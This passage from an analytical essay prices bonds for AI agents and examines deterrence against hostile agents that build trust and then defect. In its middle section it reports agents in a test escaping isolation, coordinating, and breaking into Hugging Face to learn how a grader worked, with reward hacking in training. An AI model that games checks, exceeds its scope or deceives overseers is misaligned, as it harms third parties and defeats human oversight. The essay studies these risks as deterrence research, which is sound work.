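An agent can also improve its position without breaking any rule, by working well until somebody trusts it with more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. Only actions can show reliability, so the adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser has the same reason to do this as a friendly one, until a decision comes along that is important enough to justify giving up its reputation.

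Suppose the manufacturer would never again believe an agent that had deceived it once. If deceit would earn the vendor $20,000 on any monthly order and $1 million on a contract due in December, a hostile agent would give honest advice from January to November.

The manufacturer learns little from those eleven months about whether the agent is hostile in this way. If it put the chance at 10% at the start, it should still do so in December, because a hostile agent and an honest one would have produced the same record. The record is good evidence that the agent is competent, and it rules out an agent that would have taken the first $20,000. But the agent committed no breach before December, so there were no grounds to slash its bond, and only a bond sized for the December contract could have deterred the deceit.

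Employers and lenders commonly respond to this problem by starting small. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and jointly decide how much to put at stake over time. A bad partner gains by betraying the other, which ends the relationship, while a good one prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If the stakes start low and grow, good partners can cooperate indefinitely. Watson's follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), lets the partners commit to a schedule of stakes in advance. Good and bad partners can then be told apart quickly, and good ones can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

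The stakes have to grow slowly enough that a bad partner is tempted to reveal itself early. Suppose the partner can steal whatever the other side entrusts to it, and leave aside what it would earn by cooperating. If it discounts the future by 1% a month, it does best to steal at once when the stakes grow by half a percent a month, and to wait when they grow by 10%.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyze how well this kind of sorting works when one party has the information and the other makes the decisions. A manufacturer that briefs an agent and lets it act is roughly in the informed party's position. The decision-maker may secretly be biased, and the informed party stops sharing information once it sees a biased decision. If the possible bias is large, the informed party does best by starting with small stakes and raising them at the rate that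 leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent between betraying now and waiting.

In one of their examples there are ten decisions and a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased. The stakes quadruple each time, so the tenth decision carries three quarters of the total. Their formulas imply the following for every 100 decision-makers, of whom 90 are biased:

| Decision | Share of total stakes | Biased decision-makers who betray |
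|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 20 |
| 8 | 4.7% | 40 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 20 |
| 10 | 75.0% | 10 |

Starting small exposes 80 of the 90 biased decision-makers before the decision that matters most. But 20 decision-makers reach that decision with perfect records, and half of them are biased. All ten of those betray. The calculation also assumes that the informed party sees every betrayal as soon as it happens. A manufacturer whose agent slants a few recommendations may not notice, and then the small early decisions expose far fewer bad agents.

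### Using an advantage that may disappear

Waiting is risky if the advantage might not last. A login saved for later has option value only while it works, and the manufacturer may change the password before anything worth stealing turns up. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models whether a government that has found a secret way into a rival's computers should use it now or wait.

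They describe the resource with two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that it will still work next period if its holder leaves it alone. Stealth is the chance that it will still work next period if its holder uses it now. The holder knows what is at stake today but only the likelihood of different stakes in future, so its best policy is to pick a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it. Write a for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, m for the average gain when they do, and w for the discount factor. The value of the resource is

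V = a·m / [1 − w·Persistence + a·w·(Persistence − Stealth)].

With a high threshold, the agent saves the resource for large gains instead of using it often for small ones, but the resource may stop working before a large gain becomes available.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and w is 0.9. The best thresholds for some of their cases are:

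| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes worth acting on | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

To apply this to a login, suppose each point is worth $100,000 and take the case with persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.4. In a year when the stakes are 1, using the login brings in $100,000 and leaves a 40% chance of still having it next year, which is worth about $208,000 more. Leaving it alone keeps an 80% chance, worth about $415,000, so the agent leaves it unused that year. An auditor who valued the login only by what it could take that year, $100,000, would ask for a bond of $125,000, but deterring the agent from keeping the login requires about $519,000.

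The best threshold rises when a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the same persistence and stealth, the formula sets the threshold at the top three outcomes instead of the top four. When the stakes never change, there is no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who should use them as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

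Frequent password changes lower persistence. The table suggests that going from the third row to the first cuts the login's value by more than a third and makes the agent act immediately, even at the lowest stakes. Most manufacturers should welcome that, because they would lose less from a small theft this year than from a large one later.

How realistic this is depends on the estimates of persistence and stealth. As a benchmark for persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers, so an unused flaw of that kind would stay usable for a long time. The figure is more than a decade old, though, and faster methods of finding flaws would shorten that time.

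Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to real attacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed. Its persistence was therefore probably low, but its stealth was high enough to avoid detection for 17 months. In the model, the best choice is to use such a resource quickly, and its makers apparently did. This is fairly weak support, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what the attackers had done when they estimated the stakes and probabilities.

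### Cashing in a reputation

Gatta and colleagues include both terms of the gain in a model of AI agents that can abandon one identity and start another. An agent's reputation consists of its average rating and its maturity, which is roughly the length of the track record behind that rating. A better or more mature reputation brings in more business. Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals a fixed share of what its customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it forfeits its bond and continues from a worse position, perhaps under a new name.

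A better reputation brings an agent more business, which raises both what it can earn honestly and what it can steal. In the model's baseline, an agent can steal 70% of the money it handles and earns a 6% fee for honest work. Suppose it handles $100,000 per period, its reputation no longer changes, and the cost of starting again cancels out whatever it would earn under a new name. If it values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, its honest fees are worth $60,000 in total and theft is worth $70,000, so it steals. At 95 cents, the fees are worth $120,000, so it stays honest. Both amounts grow in proportion to its business, so a better reputation widens the gap between them, making theft more tempting at 90 cents and less tempting at 95.

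A $20,000 bond would keep the less patient agent honest. Theft would then bring in only $50,000. If locking up the bond costs 3% per period, honest income falls from $6,000 to $5,400 per period, which is worth $54,000 in total.

Because of that cost, a larger bond can raise the temptation to steal. A thief loses each extra dollar of bond once, while an honest agent bears a small cost on it every period. If that cost is 7.5% per period and the agent values next period's dollar at 95 cents, the extra dollar costs the honest agent $1.50 in total, so a larger bond reduces the payoff from honesty more than the payoff from theft. An agent that would steal again under each new name loses more from a larger bond than a one-time thief, because it would forfeit a bond each time. With these figures, a larger bond makes such an agent more tempted only if it handles more than 38 times the business of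 a newcomer.

Gatta and colleagues show that a larger bond still never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as reputations change very slowly. The next table keeps the 7.5% cost and the 95 cents, and assumes a 10% fee and an agent that can steal 99% of the $100,000 it handles:

| Bond | Value of honest work | Value of theft | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $99,000 | $101,000 |
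| $50,000 | $125,000 | $49,000 | $76,000 |
| $90,000 | $65,000 | $9,000 | $56,000 |

Each increase in the bond brings agents with a lot of business closer to stealing, but they were well short of it to begin with, and theft becomes worthless before honesty does. Agents with little business, which might prefer to steal and start afresh, become less tempted as the bond grows.

This reassuring result holds only if honest work stays profitable. The model ensures this by assuming that every theft leads to slashing and that the bond is smaller than the theft. With a detection probability of 0.5, a principal who relied on the bond alone would need a bond of twice the gain from theft, or $198,000. Locking that up would cost the agent $14,850 per period, while it earns only $10,000 in fees, so honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues call this over-staking. They warn that it could make theft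 profitable in more situations, and leave the analysis to future work.

The simulations also show that agents that have to restart under a new identity after a defection generally find theft worthwhile in fewer situations than agents that can carry on with a damaged rating. But only ratings and track records can survive a defection in the model. The immediate gain is a share of the money that customers entrusted to the agent, and the model doesn't include stolen files, kept logins, influence over a customer or bets in outside markets.

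An agent could keep all of those after changing its name. The agent with the $20,000 bond stayed honest because honesty was worth $4,000 more than theft. It would steal if it could also take a price file worth $5,000 to its next identity.

### Prizes larger than any bond

No bond can deter an agent from the final theft if the prize it is working towards is larger than anyone could post. If the vendor would lose its bond with a probability of 0.8, the bond would have to exceed $62.5 million to deter it from taking the purchasing group's $50 million. If everything the vendor owns is worth $5 million, it can't post that much, and the threat of losing it all would deter only gains below $4 million.

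*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the same limit in accident law. A party is judgment proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Liability beyond what the party owns adds no deterrence, so a firm with $5 million treats a $50 million judgment much like a $5 million one, and may take too little care. The model covers careless accidents rather than deliberate theft, but a thief's possible losses have the same ceiling.

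However, the claim is wrong about the first move. The false report raised the vendor's chance of winning the prize by only four percentage points, so it was worth $2 million, and the vendor can post the $2.5 million bond needed to deter it. With $5 million to post, the vendor could credibly promise not to make such a move for any prize up to $100 million. For a larger prize, or a move that raised the chance by much more, it could not post a large enough bond to deter even the first move. A report that raised its chance of winning the same prize from 1% to 20% would be worth $9.5 million and require a bond of nearly $12 million.

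A bond on the final theft also makes the first move less attractive. If the group required the winner to post $5 million, stealing would bring in $46 million on average instead of $50 million, and the false report would be worth $1.84 million, slightly less than without the bond. If the agent reaches its position through honest work, as Sobel's adviser does, there is no earlier breach to punish, and a bond too small to deter the final theft has no effect on its behavior.

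Someone richer could put up the money. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers rules that admit only parties with enough assets or enough insurance. Either rule can lead parties to take fewer risks, but a minimum asset requirement also excludes some parties that ought to be allowed to operate despite having few assets. A $62.5 million requirement would exclude this vendor and probably most of its competitors, including honest ones.

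Insurance would let small vendors take part, but the insurer then bears the loss. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care the insured takes, and weakens them when insurers can't. An insurer that posts $62.5 million for the vendor can recover at most the vendor's $5 million, so the vendor has no more reason to fear being caught than before. The purchasing group gets its money back, but the deterrence has to come from the insurer monitoring the agent.

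It may be easier to reduce the amount any one vendor could steal. If the group divided its payments among 20 vendors, each could steal $2.5 million, and a bond of just over $3.1 million would be enough.

### Deterring the early moves

If the final theft is too large to deter, the manufacturer can try to deter the moves that lead up to it. This can work well, depending on what happens after each discovery.

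Suppose the vendor has to commit three separate breaches before it can take the $50 million, and each has a 0.8 chance of detection. If proof of any one of them gets the vendor dismissed, it completes all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The plan is then worth at most $400,000 at the outset, and a bond of just over $500,000 deters the first breach. Most of the deterrence comes from dismissal, because if the manufacturer slashes the bond but keeps the vendor on, the vendor can lose its entire $5 million and still go on to take $50 million.

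A bond that would deter any single breach can fail to deter repeated ones. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study firms that sell answers from AI models and can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Random checks catch some of the cheating, and each proven case costs the provider a fraction of its bond. Suppose the bond is $100,000, the penalty is 20% of the bond, the chance of a check is 0.5, and cheating saves $10,000 each time. The expected loss is $10,000, so the provider breaks even by cheating. After one penalty, the bond falls to $80,000 and the expected loss to $8,000, but cheating still saves $10,000.

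In this example, a provider that values next period's dollar at 95 cents would need a bond of at least $290,000 to rule out constant cheating. Shang and colleagues calculate that in three existing systems, all of which pass the usual test for a single breach, repeated cheating would add between 1.5% and 8.2% to a provider's honest earnings. Taking the whole bond after the first proven breach removes this gain because it ends the relationship. Shang and colleagues also propose a scheme in which checks and penalties depend on a provider's record and bonds are released slowly. In simulations, it cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

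Cheating of this kind is unusually easy to prove, since a checker can run the same query again and compare the answers. It is harder to prove that a false report was deliberate, because it could be an honest mistake. If the chance of proof were 0.05, as with the slightly inflated parts prices, deterring the report would take a bond of more than $40 million.

The required bond also depends on when the truth comes out, which in the original example was too late to affect the group's choice. If the manufacturer always uncovered a provable lie in time to correct the report, the vendor would keep its advantage only 20% of the time. The report would then be worth $400,000 instead of $2 million, and the required bond would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000.

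The calculation for the three breaches also assumed that each one's chance of success didn't depend on the others. If one manager has to catch all three, and the agent has already won her over, an agent that gets one breach past her will probably get the others past her too. In the extreme case, all three succeed or fail together. The vendor then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 0.8%, the plan is worth $10 million, and the bond has to exceed $12.5 million, which this vendor can't post.

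## Gains an agent values that are not money

Every gain discussed so far had a dollar value to the vendor, even where nobody could observe it. But a ledger-based bound also assumes that whoever decides to defect weighs gains and losses in money. The purchasing agent may instead pursue something the vendor could neither sell nor use.

Suppose the manufacturer's accountants grade the agent's work every month against a private checklist, and training has left the agent strongly inclined to seek high grades. If it broke into the accountants' files and read the checklist, it could get top marks without finding better suppliers. The checklist's market price is zero because no broker would pay for it, and its use value to the vendor is zero if the vendor earns nothing from higher grades. The agent might still take a large risk to read it.

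### The agent's exchange rate

To say that an agent values something means here only that it will give up other things to get it, whether or not it feels anything. Let v be what the gain is worth to the agent, in points on whatever scale best describes its choices, and let k be the number of points it counts against an action for each dollar of bond lost. Defection then has an expected payoff of v − pkS, so the bond must exceed

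v/(pk).

For a vendor that cares only about profit, points are dollars and k is 1, which gives the earlier condition G/p. For the agent, suppose the checklist is worth 100 points and the detection probability is 0.8:

| Points per dollar lost (k) | Most the agent would lose for the checklist | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.001 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
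| 0.00001 | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| 0 | Any amount | No bond is enough |

The checklist would sell for nothing in every one of these rows. The rows differ in the agent's exchange rate, v/k, the number of dollars it would sacrifice for the gain. As k approaches zero, the required bond grows without limit, and well before k reaches zero, the bond exceeds the $5 million that the vendor can post.

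### Goals ranked above money

An agent might also have no exchange rate between grades and money. Suppose it always picks the action with the best chance of a top grade and considers money only to break ties. If honest work gives it a 60% chance of a top grade and reading the checklist raises that to 90%, it will read the checklist, even if it could lose a billion-dollar bond by doing so.

An agent that never thinks about the bond behaves as if it would sacrifice a billion dollars for a tiny improvement in its chances. It is hard to believe that any agent would make that trade, so failing to think about the bond is a much more plausible explanation.

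Such an agent can still be deterred by a loss it cares about. If proof of the breach brings a failing grade, reading the checklist gives only an 18% chance of a top grade (0.2 × 90%), and honest work is better. The penalty fails to deter when honest work is unlikely to succeed. If the month's task is so hard that honest work has only a 5% chance, reading the checklist is better and the agent defects.

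### Who minds losing the bond

The case against bonding AI agents has three premises: the operator owns the bond, the agent may not take its loss into account, and the agent's exchange rate may be unstable.

In most proposed schemes, the money at stake belongs to the agent's operator, but that does little to settle whether the agent cares about losing it. An agent can give weight to its operator's money if it was trained to. It may also mind losing money that pays for something it needs, such as computing time. Giving the agent its own account would not make it care about losing money if nothing it wants depends on the balance.

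The operator can help make the second premise true by describing the bond in the agent's instructions, since an agent can't respond to a bond it doesn't know about. But an agent that knows about the loss may still not give it weight, and it may not think of the bond when it matters.

Instability in k is more harmful. Suppose the gain is worth 10,000 points and k is usually 1, but in one situation out of ten it drops to 0.01, perhaps because of the task's wording. A bond based on the average k of about 0.9 would be about $13,900. That is enough in nine situations out of ten, but in the tenth the bond would have to exceed $1.25 million. With the $13,900 bond, an agent that meets 20 independent opportunities has an 88% chance of defecting at least once.

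These premises are a good reason not to rely on a bond to deter the software directly. But a bond might still deter the operator, who minds losing money and who selects, trains and supervises the agent.

Suppose precautions cost the operator C and reduce the probability of defection by d. They pay for themselves when the bond exceeds

C/(pd).

Neither v nor k appears in this formula, so using it doesn't require knowing what the agent values. If monitoring costs the vendor $32,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a defection from 10% to 2%, and the detection probability is 0.8, then monitoring is worthwhile for the vendor when the bond exceeds $500,000.

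This is a weaker form of deterrence. Even a very large bond leaves the remaining 2% chance in place, and the calculation resembles accident law more than the punishment of a thief. Deterrence also depends on what the operator believes. A vendor that puts the chance of defection at 1%, and expects monitoring to lower it to 0.2%, would buy the same monitoring only if the bond were more than $5 million. A vendor that never thinks of the possibility sees no benefit from precautions, so no bond will make it pay for them.

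### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get something with no obvious resale value. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use flaws in software. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents gained access to production systems and credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

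OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior on site for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test was scored.

The agents hoped that records of earlier runs, stored at Hugging Face, would reveal how an automated grader worked. They believed the grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in an unintended way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted the answers themselves, and OpenAI's August report likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks.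 Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent gave. The tags included:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
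| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so these counts don't separate the two explanations. When the analysis system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully and consider the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the tagging, also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack and tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

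The finding about the scorer is therefore plausible but not certain. The disagreement matters less for sizing a bond, because in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. The code and credentials they took may have had a market price, but nothing in either account suggests that the agents meant to sell them.

The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case of defection than the three Claude breaches, where the models mostly misjudged the limits of the exercise. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

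Some agents did weigh costs against benefits, but they measured both by their effect on the test. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have ruined its own run. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, so it called the experiment off. Another agent was reluctant to give up its large remaining budget of work for the group. It agreed to do so after reasoning that it would probably fail anyway, because it had already seen its answer in an unintended way. The threat of a failing grade would therefore have had little effect on that agent.

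The agents' beliefs about detection were just as narrow. They often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but rarely about whether people would catch them. In the deterrence condition, p must be the chance of punishment as the defector sees it. For an agent that doesn't consider human investigators, that chance is close to zero, even if the operator reads every transcript afterwards.

A few agents held back for reasons unrelated to a penalty. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Such restraint was rare, and no agent tried to alert a human.

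### What OpenAI could have foreseen

If the bond works through the operator, the operator needs warning. According to its own report, OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using a shared software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the service had failed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

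Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI could hardly have predicted that agents would attack an outside company to learn about a grader that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, didn't make the check the agents suspected. But it didn't need to predict this, because by July 6 it knew that agents in this same test had broken out of their assigned limits, and keeping the tests shut down would have protected any outside target. A large bond would have raised the expected cost of restarting on July 7, so the operator reply is somewhat persuasive here.

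It is unclear whether a bond would have changed the decision. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't appreciate the significance of the agents' communication at the time, although staff had seen it. The firm would have lost the bond, but an employee on call decided whether to stop the run. A bond helps only if it gives the firm a reason to get such information to the people who can act on it. OpenAI also had plenty to lose without a bond, as the cost of its later investigations shows.

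The reply is weakest on training, because an operator that doesn't know it is teaching its agent to cheat can't be deterred from doing so. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. In later reviews, OpenAI found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

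Supervision looks more promising. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, possibly by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left those safeguards out of the original test to measure the models' full abilities. A bond would at least attach a financial cost to leaving them out.

The operator could also have changed the tasks. OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Finding and removing impossible tasks might have prevented more trouble than any penalty, and it wouldn't have required knowing what the agents value.

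Hugging Face, the victim, would have had no claim on an ordinary bond, because OpenAI was both principal and operator in these tests and nobody had promised anything to outsiders like Hugging Face.

### Asking models what they would trade

One way to find an agent's exchange rate is to ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each one.

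They then gave every outcome a score that varies at random around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If the averages are equal, the model chooses x half the time. The better these scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. Larger models did better on this measure, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

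To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

*Utility Engineering* estimates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

A tenfold exchange rate can reflect a strong preference, or a slight one in a model whose choices barely depend on quantity. Suppose two goods have the same a, so that the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. If a is 1, a tenfold rate requires a Δb of 2.3, and with a combined variance of 1 the model would choose the favored good 99% of the time when the quantities are equal. If a is 0.1, a Δb of 0.23 is enough, and the model would choose the favored good only 59% of the time.

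The wording of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Averaging over many questions can reveal a pattern that direct answers don't show, but an agent at work faces one particular wording, and the average may not describe how it responds to that wording. A forced choice also makes a model with no view pick something, and a consistent lean towards one phrase would look the same as a preference for what the phrase describes.

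The logarithmic curve would also make the required bond grow exponentially with the agent's gain. The condition S > v/(pk) assumes that every dollar lost counts equally. If an agent's aversion to losing S dollars instead followed a ln S, the bond would have to exceed e^(v/(pa)). With p = 0.8 and a = 1, a gain worth 8 points would require a bond of about $22,000, and a gain worth 16 points would require about $485 million. This extrapolates from a curve fitted to other goods, but it shows how much the required bond depends on the assumption that every dollar counts equally.

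In their experiments with money, models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount for each extra month of waiting gets smaller. At a hypothetical rate of 10% a month, a loss due in a year would count for 1/(1 + 0.1 × 12), or about 45% of its face value, so a bond slashed a year after the breach would have to be 2.2 times as large as one slashed immediately. The main analysis excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, and a principal couldn't use this method to price a bond for them.

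Stated preferences may not predict conduct. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest score just over 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the scores capture more than a habit of answering A or B. But the models were only stating a choice, and nothing was at stake. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face said that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway.

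A closer test for the purchasing agent would put it in a realistic simulation, let it choose between a better grade and its operator's money, and vary the amount and the wording. The result would still apply only to situations like those simulated, and an agent that recognized the test might behave differently.

### Paying an agent to cooperate

A developer could offer an agent something it wants instead of threatening a loss it may not care about. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes this for AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking control. If such an AI helped make later systems safe, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI and the trustees would decide how to spend the money, within limits that rule out harm. Most of it would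 stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The escrowed payment works much like a bond, because the AI loses it if somebody proves misconduct. The difference is that the money goes to things the AI values, which makes k positive by design. If R is the payment and c is the chance, in the AI's view, that the developer will keep its promise, the payment has to exceed

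v/(pck).

Suppose defection is worth 100 points to the AI, each dollar spent on its goals is worth 0.002 points, and p is 0.8. A fully credible offer must exceed $62,500. If the AI sees only an even chance of being paid, the minimum doubles to $125,000. Raising the offer helps only up to a point. Stastny and colleagues warn that implausibly large promises are less credible, and a $1 million offer that the AI gives a 5% chance of being honored is worth less to it than a certain $62,500.

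According to the proposal, the main obstacle is credibility. An AI has reason to doubt a developer's promises because it isn't a legal person and can't sue, and because developers sometimes train models on invented facts. The foundation is meant to give the AI someone other than the developer to trust. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because admitting misalignment gives the developer information it could use against the AI. A reader of the proposal suggests promising a reward for good conduct without asking for any admission.

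The payment needed to keep an AI from defecting depends on how much it values additional resources. Consider an AI with a 0.5% chance of controlling everything. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, it will want at least 0.5% of everything. If a thousandth of the total would give it half of all it could ever want, it would readily accept that share. Stastny and colleagues expect powerful AIs of the first kind to ignore any affordable offer, so they focus on weaker ones. A payment held in escrow for years is also unlikely to persuade an AI that strongly prefers immediate rewards.

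*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, because these rely less on long-term promises. If an agent's goal is to pass a test, the deal could even offer it a passing grade. OpenAI could have given full credit to any agent that showed that its task was impossible, and would have given up almost nothing by doing so. Agents would then have a reason to falsely claim that tasks were impossible, so somebody would have to check their claims. Proving that a flaw can't be exploited may be harder than exploiting one.

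## Setting a bond without knowing how the gain will be used

A manufacturer can list everything its purchasing agent will be able to read and access, but it can't know how the vendor would use it. Howard's formula for the value of information requires knowing the holder's options and beliefs, and the option value of a login depends on a forecast of what it will open. Whoever sets a bond before the job starts lacks most of this information.

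### A limit that holds for every use of a leak

For leaked data, computer scientists start from a gain function, which is a table of what an adversary earns from each action for each possible value of a secret. The vendor that wanted to know the current supplier's sealed price had this one:

| | Sealed price is high | Sealed price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Normal bid | $500,000 | $0 |
| Aggressive bid | $100,000 | $100,000 |

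With the two prices equally likely, the leak raised the vendor's expected gain from $250,000 to $300,000, a factor of 1.2. A vendor with other bids or beliefs would get a different factor. The leakage capacity is the largest factor possible for any belief and any table with no negative entries. Researchers usually express it in bits, where b bits means a factor of 2ᵇ.

It isn't obvious that a largest factor exists, since there are infinitely many possible tables. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, build on an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, which shows that it does. Write C(x, y) for the probability that the adversary sees y when the secret is x. Then

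2ᵇ = Σᵧ maxₓ C(x, y).

A leak of b bits therefore multiplies expected gain by at most 2ᵇ, for every prior belief and every non-negative gain function. The reason is short. If π(x) is the adversary's belief that the secret is x, and g(w, x) is what action w earns, the expected gain after the leak is

Σᵧ max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

Replacing each C(x, y) with its largest value for that y can't lower the total, because no g is negative. The new total is exactly 2ᵇ times the expected gain before the leak.

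For a leak without noise, the formula depends only on how many different outputs the adversary might see. A yes-or-no answer has a capacity of one bit, and a file that shows which of eight bands a price falls in has a capacity of three. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends this counting rule to noise-free systems in which the adversary can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. So if the purchasing agent can only ask a tool whether a quote beats the current supplier's price, ten answers give it at most ten bits, however it chooses its questions. But a copied file of one kilobyte can hold 8,192 bits, so the limit is too high to be useful.

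Alvim and colleagues illustrate noise with a cancer test that comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 7% of people who don't. The test can multiply someone's expected gain by at most 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. Suppose one person in 125 has the disease. Someone who wins a prize for the right diagnosis gains nothing from the test, because "no cancer" is still the better guess after a positive result. Someone who earns 124 times as much for spotting a cancer as for clearing a healthy person gets the full factor of 1.83. The capacity of 1.83 covers both uses of the same leak.

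### Correlated secrets

The adversary may care about a secret that the leaked data doesn't mention. Alvim and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which anyone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from statistics about Lithuanian women.

In such cases, the leak still multiplies the expected gain from the other secret by at most 2ᵇ, no matter how that secret is related to the leaked data, and b is calculated from the leak alone. Mestel shows that there are always correlated secrets that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

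Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, give an example with three possible passwords, A, B and C. A user with the same password on Facebook and Twitter must replace the Facebook one with a different one. An onlooker then glimpses a letter that is not the new Facebook password. This raises the chance of guessing the new password from one in three to one in two, and it raises the chance of guessing the unchanged Twitter password by the same amount. Both increases equal the limit that the capacity formula gives for the glimpse, a factor of 1.5. If the user had been free to keep the old password, the glimpse would have revealed nothing about Twitter.

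This helps with an operator that works for several clients, because the theorem holds for every prior belief, including those of a vendor that already has files from elsewhere. But the theorem limits only the factor, so if the Twitter account is worth a thousand times as much as the Facebook account, the same glimpse is also worth a thousand times as much.

### From a factor to a sum of money

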